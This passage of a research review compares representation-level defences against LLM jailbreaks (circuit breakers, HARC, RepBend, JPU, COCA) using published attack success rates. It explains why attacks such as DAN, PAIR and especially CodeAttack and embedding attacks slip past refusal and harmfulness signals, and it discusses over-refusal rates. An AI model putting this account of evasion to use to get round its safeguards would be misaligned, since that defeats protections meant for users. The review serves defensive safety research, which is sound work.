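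The transfer may partly reflect a general push towards refusal. On most of these models, subtracting a jailbreak vector also moves activations in the direction of harmfulness, and Ball and colleagues found that this shift can make a model refuse harmless questions. Subtracting the vectors reduced MMLU scores too, by up to 16 percentage points on Qwen, where it had stopped nearly all the attacks. The sample didn't include multi-turn attacks, for which Husieva and Alvarez found less similar directions.

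Attacks can also differ in whether they suppress the model's refusal signal, its harmfulness signal, or both. Xie and colleagues found that activations on jailbreak prompts were less similar to the refusal direction than those on plain harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. DAN, which asks the model to play a character without rules, suppressed refusal but left harmfulness in place. PAIR did the opposite. CodeAttack suppressed both, so its prompts produced activations close to those for harmless requests.

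Once the models began to write harmful answers, their activations under DAN and PAIR resembled those for other harmful answers. This supports the assumption behind circuit breakers that different attacks lead to similar activations in the answer. CodeAttack's answers, however, activated both directions only weakly, which may explain its success against circuit breakers.

If the harmfulness signal remains during an attack, a detector can use it without training on that attack. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, from the clusters they had found at the last token of plain requests. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. Given the results from Chua and colleagues, Latent Guard would probably do worse on CodeAttack.

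### Whether an intervention finds the intended concept

A defence that acts on harmfulness itself should work against jailbreaks absent from its training data. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this as a test. They describe a defence as a function $r$ that removes information about the label $z$ (harmful or harmless) from an activation $v$ but keeps the useful content.

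In the linear case, $r(v)=Pv+b$, and the condition for erasing harmfulness is

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(v,z)=0.$$

For example, suppose harmful activations average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1). Setting the first coordinate to 2 everywhere gives both groups the same average and preserves the content in the second coordinate. No linear classifier can then do better than one that ignores the activation.

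Giving harmful and harmless activations the same average doesn't remove non-linear information. Suppose that harmful activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear method has nothing to erase. But harmful activations are exactly those whose coordinates have the same sign, and later layers of the model could still use this pattern.

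Yang and colleagues also present a theorem about the non-linear case, but it is false as stated. They claim that any erasure of harmfulness that keeps some information distorts the activations more than replacing them all with their average. Suppose the activations have two independent coordinates, one encoding harm and the other topic, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Setting the harm coordinate to 0 and keeping the topic coordinate erases harm with an average squared distortion of 1, while replacing both with their average gives a distortion of 2. Erasing harm necessarily removes useful content only if the two are entangled, and whether they are is an empirical question.

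Their method, COCA, is meant to make harmfulness easier to isolate by changing the training answers. GPT-4o rewrites each refusal so that it starts with reasoning about the request, followed by a list of the concepts involved, a check for unsafe concepts, and the refusal itself. The researchers combined this data with circuit breakers and with two ways of training a model's activations, ReFT and LoFiT. ReFT learns a small edit to a layer's activations, and LoFiT adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

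| Method | COCA data | Llama-3.1-8B: plain requests | Llama-3.1-8B: CodeAttack | Llama-3.1-8B: six jailbreaks | Qwen2.5-7B: six jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | No | 6.0 | 83.0 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| ReFT | Yes | 0.7 | 48.0 | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| LoFiT | No | 2.5 | 77.0 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| LoFiT | Yes | 0.0 | 36.0 | 10.4 | 16.9 |
| Circuit breakers | No | 0.0 | 40.0 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Circuit breakers | Yes | 0.0 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 6.4 |

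Without COCA, LoFiT stopped nearly all plain requests but let through almost half of the jailbreaks, so it had learned something narrower than harmfulness. COCA greatly improved both ReFT and LoFiT, but ordinary circuit breakers still had a lower average than either method with COCA. Yang and colleagues object that circuit breakers produce incoherent text. That is a real disadvantage, but the results show that a model can resist unseen jailbreaks without data like COCA's.

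The evidence that COCA works by simplifying the activations is also limited. It is mainly a two-dimensional plot in which harmful and harmless prompts separate more clearly. The model also writes out its reasoning before answering, and that alone could improve its refusals. When the researchers replaced the specific concepts with a generic phrase such as "violation of ethical guidelines", all six jailbreaks succeeded more often. Naming the particular harm therefore seems to help, which is hard to explain if the model needs only a general signal of harm.

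### Why a readable direction may not help training

In the vector example, a probe that reads the first coordinate detects both malware and propaganda. But rerouting the malware activation doesn't have to change that coordinate, because the rerouting loss only requires the new vector to be at least 90 degrees from (4, 3, 0). Training can achieve this in several ways.

| What training changes | New malware vector | New propaganda vector | Rerouting loss on propaganda |
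|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the shared coordinate by −9/16 | (−2.25, 3, 0) | (−2.25, 0, 3) | 0 |
| Multiplies the malware coordinate by −16/9 | (4, −5.33, 0) | (4, 0, 3) | 1 |

Changing either the shared coordinate or the malware coordinate reduces the loss on malware to zero, but only changing the shared coordinate protects against propaganda. Including refused propaganda requests in the retain set could make training more likely to change the malware coordinate, because changing the shared one would raise the retain loss.

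Interventions by Shah and colleagues also show that detecting harmfulness along a direction doesn't mean that removing the direction will change behaviour much. When they removed the dominant harmfulness direction from Llama-3.1, the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench rose only from 89% to 91%. After they removed the direction a probe had found for one kind of harm, a new probe could still detect that harm accurately. The model may represent the same information in several places, so disrupting one of them may not stop the harmful answer. Pushing activations away from the dominant direction had a larger effect, cutting AutoDAN's success rate from 94% to 50%.

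HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues propose, acts on shared directions deliberately. For a harmful request, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosines of the activations with the harmfulness and refusal directions. One of its losses is

$$L_h=\max(0,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

which falls to zero once both cosines reach the margin $m$. Similar losses apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer and keep both cosines low on harmless text. The researchers also trained the model on written refusals. The harmful requests came from the circuit breaker set. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with ordinary refusal training on the same data for comparison.

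| Model | Attack | None | Refusal training | Circuit breakers | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 47.0 | 4.7 | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| | Persuasion | 65.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| | CodeAttack | 35.0 | 45.5 | 27.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 74.8 | 15.7 | 51.5 | 14.0 |
| | Persuasion | 72.8 | 27.5 | 48.3 | 4.0 |
| | CodeAttack | 41.7 | 50.5 | 39.2 | 34.0 |

HARC did well against PAIR and persuasion but barely affected CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues explain that the loss can strengthen only components already present in the activations, and CodeAttack's activations contain very little of the two it targets. This limitation isn't absolute, since HARC reduced CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2% on the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

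The shared directions don't account for all of HARC's protection, since refusal training alone did about as well against PAIR. Their clearest benefit on Llama may be fewer unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, a test of over-refusal, HARC refused 3.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 23.9% after refusal training. The circuit breaker figures for Qwen also depend heavily on the setup, since PAIR succeeded only 7.8% of the time in Yang and colleagues' tests.

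HARC's training data covered many harms, so these results don't show whether acting on a shared direction protects a category that the training left out. Researchers could test this directly by training on a few categories, such as cybercrime, harassment and chemical weapons, and excluding misinformation from every step, including the calculation of the directions. They would train one model to change only the component those categories share and another to change only the components specific to each, by equal amounts. If the shared component matters, only the first model should resist requests for misinformation, and restoring the original component while that model answers should make it comply again. They would also ask harmless questions on the same subject to check for over-refusal. A third model, trained with ordinary rerouting on the same data, would show which of the two kinds of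 component the standard loss tends to change.

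## Training on broad mixtures of harms and attack styles

If different harms share only part of their internal representation, training on many harms and jailbreak styles can cover more of that representation. RepBend (2025) trains on a broad mixture of harms and attack styles, while JPU (2026) mixes attack styles over a small set of requests. In their developers' tests, both resist jailbreaks better on average than circuit breakers. But none of those tests clearly uses a kind of harm that was absent from training, and several use jailbreaks much like the ones in training.

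### RepBend's four loss terms

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, introduced RepBend in April 2025. Like circuit breakers, it trains small adapters and compares the new model's activations, $M'(p)$, with the original model's, $M(p)$, on the same text $p$. Let $v_s$ be the difference $M'(p)-M(p)$ on safe text and $v_u$ the same difference on harmful requests with harmful answers. The loss is

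$$L=\tfrac12\lVert v_s\rVert_2-\alpha\lVert v_u\rVert_2-\beta\,\mathrm{cos\_sim}(A_u)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(M\,|\,M').$$

1. The term in $v_s$ keeps activations on safe text near their original values. Safe text includes refusals of harmful requests as well as harmless conversations.
2. The term in $v_u$ rewards the model for moving its activations on harmful answers away from the original ones.
3. $A_u$ contains the new model's activations on harmful requests, whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows. The third term rewards a high average cosine similarity between all pairs in it.
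4. The KL term penalizes changes to the output probabilities on safe text.

RepBend's second term allows solutions that the rerouting loss doesn't. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the value Yousefpour and colleagues used, doubling an activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8) lowers RepBend's loss by 2.5, half the distance moved, but leaves the rerouting loss at its maximum. The second term also keeps falling without limit as the vector moves farther away, so the other terms and the length of training have to limit the damage.

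The third term pushes all the activations in $A_u$ to be alike. Because the first term holds refusals roughly in place, this should pull the harmful activations towards refusal. When the researchers removed the third term on Llama-3, harmful answers increased sharply, though its exact weight mattered little. RepBend still sometimes produces garbled text instead of a refusal, as it did on 3 of 320 HarmBench requests on Llama-3 and more often on Mistral.

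### Training data and results

Yousefpour and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from each of three datasets. WildGuardMix, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built in *WildGuard* to train a moderation model, covers 13 kinds of harm in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), contains direct requests and jailbreaks, along with harmless prompts that resemble them. UltraChat contains ordinary conversations.

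The WildTeaming procedure produced the synthetic jailbreaks in both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Its developers used GPT-4 to identify jailbreak tactics in 16,854 prompts from real chat logs, such as opening with a content warning or disguising the harm as humour, then grouped the tactics into 5,688 clusters. A language model then rewrites a plain request using several tactics at once, between two and seven in WildGuardMix. The 2024 circuit breaker set, by contrast, consists mainly of short requests and answers.

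The tables below compare RepBend with RMU and two versions of circuit breakers. "Retrained" means Yousefpour and colleagues trained the model in their own setup, apparently on the same data as RepBend. "Released" means the public model from 2024. The first five tests need no access to the model's internals. TrustLLM combines 13 jailbreaks, DAN uses prompts collected from online communities, and PAP rewrites requests as persuasive appeals.

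Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, ASR in %:

| Test | None | RMU | Circuit breakers, retrained | Circuit breakers, released | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 53.0 | 7.5 | 16.3 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| HarmBench, direct | 50.9 | 3.8 | 16.3 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| DAN | 58.0 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| TrustLLM | 44.3 | 32.3 | 19.0 | 24.3 | 4.8 |
| PAP | 26.3 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| GCG | 68.1 | 11.6 | 25.0 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
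| Prefilling | 95.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Input embeddings | 89.6 | 50.8 | 55.8 | 21.7 | 2.5 |
| Average | 60.6 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 11.7 | 3.2 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ASR in %:

| Test | None | RMU | Circuit breakers, retrained | Circuit breakers, released | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 15.5 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| HarmBench, direct | 22.2 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 13.4 | 0.3 |
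| DAN | 9.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| TrustLLM | 11.0 | 10.3 | 0.8 | 10.8 | 3.5 |
| PAP | 12.8 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| GCG | 36.9 | 11.9 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 85.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Input embeddings | 79.6 | 28.3 | 41.7 | 23.8 | 3.3 |
| Average | 34.0 | 10.8 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 3.1 |

On Llama-3, nearly all of RepBend's lead over the retrained circuit breakers comes from the embedding attack. Across the other seven tests, RepBend averages 3.1% and the circuit breakers average 3.8%. On Mistral, RepBend leads on every test, and the averages across the same seven tests are 3.4% and 14.2%.

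Comparing the two versions of circuit breakers gives a rough test of whether broader training data helps. On Llama-3, the version retrained on broader data did better than the released one on the five black-box tests, averaging 2.9% against 6.6%, but worse on the three white-box tests, averaging 18.0% against 10.2%. On Mistral, it did worse on both groups. Training on thousands of written jailbreaks therefore didn't reliably make circuit breakers more robust, although the training settings also changed.

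The next table shows the percentage of prompts each model answered on two over-refusal tests, where higher is better, and its average score on eight capability benchmarks.

| Defence | Mistral: XSTest | WildJailbreak, harmless | Capability | Llama-3: XSTest | WildJailbreak, harmless | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 100.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| RMU | 78.4 | 90.4 | 47.3 | 76.9 | 72.4 | 54.8 |
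| Circuit breakers, retrained | 86.9 | 97.6 | 59.0 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 66.6 |
| Circuit breakers, released | 86.2 | 82.0 | 58.9 | 85.8 | 52.4 | 66.5 |
| RepBend | 84.9 | 93.6 | 57.7 | 84.1 | 89.2 | 65.9 |

RepBend lost little on any of these measures, whereas RMU lost about 12 points of capability on both models. Broad data seems to have reduced over-refusal more than it improved resistance to attacks. The released Llama-3 circuit breakers answered 52.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, while the retrained version answered 89.2%. However, WildTeaming also produced harmless jailbreak-like prompts for the training data, so the test prompts resemble ones used in training. The two versions hardly differ on XSTest, which comes from a different source.

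Yousefpour and colleagues also tried RepBend on Qwen2.5-14B, changing only the learning rate and the number of steps. Compliance with direct HarmBench requests fell from 17.2% to 7.5%, a smaller relative drop than on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

### Which of RepBend's tests are held out

Yousefpour and colleagues treat WildGuardTest as the only test from the same distribution as the training data, but the other seven tests are closer to that data than this division implies.

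| Test | Harm categories | Source of the requests | Attack style |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Same | Separate split of the same synthetic data | Same pool of tactics |
| HarmBench | Broadly covered | Different benchmark | Direct requests, common in training |
| DAN | Probably covered | Online communities | Written jailbreaks, likely to resemble the mined ones |
| TrustLLM | Probably covered | Different benchmark | 13 jailbreaks, some probably familiar |
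| PAP | Probably covered | Requests that another model rewrote | Persuasion, possibly familiar |
| GCG | As HarmBench | HarmBench | Optimized suffixes, apparently absent |
| Prefilling | Probably covered | Separate set of 240 requests | Harmful openings, which also occur in the training answers |
| Input embeddings | Probably covered | Separate set of 240 requests | Optimized embeddings, absent |

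None of these tests deliberately excludes a harm category from training. The closest to an accidental exclusion is copyright, which is not among the six categories into which Zou and colleagues split their circuit-breaker training data. The released circuit-breaker model wrote out song lyrics that RepBend refused to provide. If many of the 320 HarmBench requests involve copyright, that could explain why the released circuit-breaker models complied with 13.4% of them here but with only 1.2% and 4.9% of direct requests in the 2024 evaluation.

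The overlap in attack style is harder to measure. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports 510 clusters of tactics in a sample of DAN prompts, 280 in TrustLLM and 118 in PAP, but not how many of these also occur among the 5,688 clusters from chat logs. People often paste jailbreaks from online communities into chatbots, so the overlap with DAN could be large. Clustering all the tactics together would measure the overlap with little work.

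Although WildGuardTest was the most familiar test, it had the highest attack success rate against RepBend on both models. Its prompts may simply be harder.

The best evidence that RepBend generalizes to unseen attacks comes from GCG and the embedding attack, which had success rates of 2.5% to 5.0%. But SCAV, which also optimizes embeddings, succeeded much more often. It succeeded on 39.1% of HarmBench requests against RepBend on Llama-3 and 23.8% on Mistral, compared with 58.4% and 59.7% on the original models.

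### JPU and its mixed jailbreak set

Wang, Jian and colleagues, a different team from the one behind DELMAN, published *JPU* (Jailbreak Path Unlearning) in January 2026. The method starts with a small collection of jailbreaks and keeps changing it as the model improves. Each round of training has three steps.

1. Draw jailbreaks from a buffer of about 200 and measure the loss on a standard refusal. Keep those with a loss above 0.5, since the model doesn't yet refuse them reliably, and generate variations on them.
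2. Trace which weights contribute most to the word "Sure" at the start of an answer. Select those that matter for jailbreaks but not for ordinary text.
3. Train mainly those weights to produce a refusal and to bring the activations closer to a set of safe ones, while an additional loss preserves ordinary answers.

For testing, the researchers built MIX-JAIL, a set of about 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six methods. They applied 1,481 attacks to the same 50 AdvBench requests, which gives 74,050 prompts before filtering. The attacks include 481 templates from GPTFuzzer, 475 from ReNeLLM, 488 suffixes from AmpleGCG, 24 prompts from JailBroken, 9 from AutoDAN-Turbo and 4 from CodeChameleon. The set is therefore narrower than its size suggests. Three methods account for 97.5% of the attacks, so a defence could fail completely against CodeChameleon and the overall average would barely change.

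The training buffer uses five of the six methods, all except JailBroken, and draws its requests from the same 50. Wang and colleagues describe the buffer's templates as held out, so the exact jailbreaks in the test may be new, but the methods, requests and kinds of harm are mostly the same as in training.

Their other tests overlap less with training. The table gives ASR in percent. "Decoding" means changing the model's settings for picking its next token, such as randomness, instead of changing the prompt.

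| Test | Overlap with training | Llama-2: none | Circuit breakers | JPU | Llama-3: none | Circuit breakers | JPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIX-JAIL | Same requests, five of six methods | 21.2 | 11.2 | 4.4 | 16.4 | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| GCG, AdvBench | Some requests, similar suffixes | 11.5 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| AutoDAN, AdvBench | Some requests, related method | 20.8 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
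| Decoding, MaliciousInstruct | Different request set, attack absent | 19.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The decoding test is the best evidence that JPU generalizes, because neither the attack nor the request set was used in training. JPU did better than circuit breakers on this test with both models. On Llama-3, JPU made much less difference on MIX-JAIL, although that test overlaps most with its training data.

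A breakdown for Llama-2 also shows that an attack method included in training can still succeed. After JPU training, ReNeLLM succeeded 12.5% of the time, even though the buffer contained examples of it. JailBroken, the only method absent from the buffer, succeeded 3.2% of the time. Without the rates for the undefended model, it's impossible to tell how much JPU reduced each.

JPU's side effects were small. On XSTest, it lowered the refusal rate from 28.8% to 22.4% for Llama-2 and from 3.2% to 1.6% for Llama-3, while circuit breakers raised both rates slightly. JPU lowered MT-Bench scores by about 0.1 points.

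Wang and colleagues also compared buffers with one, two and three types of attack, starting with code-based prompts, then adding automatically varied templates and then suffixes. At every level of diversity, continually updating the buffer worked better than leaving it fixed. But if each type kept its 66 examples, the larger mixtures also contained two or three times as many examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity.

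### Category proportions in preference training

A broad dataset can still contain very little about some harms. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) measured what happens to such categories under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a safe answer more probable relative to an unsafe one. The DPO loss acts only on output probabilities, not on representations, so the results may not carry over to rerouting or RepBend.

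The researchers started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the safety guardrails, and trained them on data from a cleaned set of 10,931 pairs of answers. The harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 14% of the training set but 39% of the test set. After standard DPO, the models answered harmfully 29.7% of the time in those categories and 16.5% of the time in the rest.

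A staged curriculum lowered the two rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. It orders the pairs by how much closer the untrained model's own answer is to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training moves through three stages from easy to hard, gradually adding harder pairs within each stage. Each stage starts with the model from the previous stage.

The gain was largest in the rare categories in percentage points, as Kumar and colleagues emphasize, but the relative reductions are almost equal, at 75% and 73%. The common group also includes prompts that are "not clearly harmful", the category where standard DPO had its highest rate, 51.8%. Without that category, the rate for common harms, calculated from the published figures, is 13.8% under standard DPO and 2.3% under the curriculum, a relative reduction of 84%. The curriculum therefore didn't close the relative gap between rare and common harms.

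A category's share of the training data is also a poor predictor of its harmful response rate on its own. Illegal activity made up 26.1% of the data and had a rate of 21.6% under standard DPO, while child sexual abuse made up 0.9% and had a rate of 0.0%. Malware made up 2.1% and had a rate of 24.2%, which the curriculum cut to 3.8%. Categories may differ in how readily the models comply, how ambiguous the requests are, and how much they resemble other training data. The study doesn't change one category's share while keeping the rest the same, so it can't show that scarcity caused the higher rates.

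### Breadth with the number of examples held fixed

Adding harm categories to the training data usually adds examples too, and either change could improve protection. No published study seems to vary the number of categories in training with a representation-level loss while keeping the total number of examples fixed.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, come closest, although they used ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus a small number of safety examples, chosen at random or evenly across harm categories. The table gives ASR in percent on SALAD-Bench.

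| Safety examples | Random | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 49.5 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

Balancing the categories improved results by four points at 150 examples and by about a point or less at the other sizes shown, while going from 50 to 1,000 examples improved them by more than 40 points. Pham and colleagues conclude that diversity is crucial, but they compared two broad datasets, since a random sample from a varied pool already covers many categories. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how a narrow dataset of the same size would perform.

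Kumar and colleagues also halved the data while keeping the same mixture of easy and hard pairs. Under the curriculum, the share of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 0.4% to 53.3% for Qwen3-8B but only from 5.4% to 6.0% for Llama-3. These are single training runs, but they suggest that the number of examples can matter much more for one model than for another.

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) keeps the harm categories fixed more strictly, training part of a mixture-of-experts model (one that combines several specialized sub-networks) on 20, 50 or 100 safe examples from each of the same four categories. In one version, safety scores rose from 88.0 to 93.9 for animal abuse and from 80.0 to 87.8 for physical harm, neither of which was among the four. More examples of the same harms can therefore improve behaviour on other harms, though the physical harm score rose less or hardly at all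 in two larger versions.

Guard models, separate classifiers that detect bad behaviour, provide further evidence. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compares several guards, each trained with one additional dataset, against a guard trained on all the additional datasets except the one under test. The more varied training reliably improved detection of scheming but had little or negative effect on detection of some other failures. For attack styles, *WildTeaming at Scale* found that fine-tuning on either plain requests or jailbreaks improved safety on the other, and that mixing them worked best.

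An experiment on rerouting could directly separate the effect of breadth from that of quantity. Researchers would reserve four of twelve harm categories for testing and train on one, two, four or eight of the others, always with 2,400 harmful examples divided equally among them. They would vary the number of attack styles in the same way, using the same underlying requests each time, and reserve other styles, such as code and long conversations, for testing. Three random selections for each of the 16 combinations would require 48 runs per model. Zou and colleagues needed 20 minutes for one run, so training would take about 16 hours on one GPU at that rate, though testing would take longer.

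For the results to be meaningful, the researchers would have to keep the retain set and the number of steps the same across runs, and remove examples that fit both a trained and a reserved category. Refusals in the retain set may stop protection from spreading, so the researchers should leave out refusals on the reserved subjects at first, then add them in a second series of runs. They would also need to measure the undefended model's compliance rate for each reserved category, and include harmless questions on the same subjects to detect over-refusal.

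An intermediate number of categories might work best. As in the vector example, each added category may bring less protection than the last. If the total number of examples is fixed, each added category also leaves fewer examples for the others, perhaps too few to learn from. Repeating the runs with 600 and 1,200 total examples would show how many extra examples match the benefit of one extra category.
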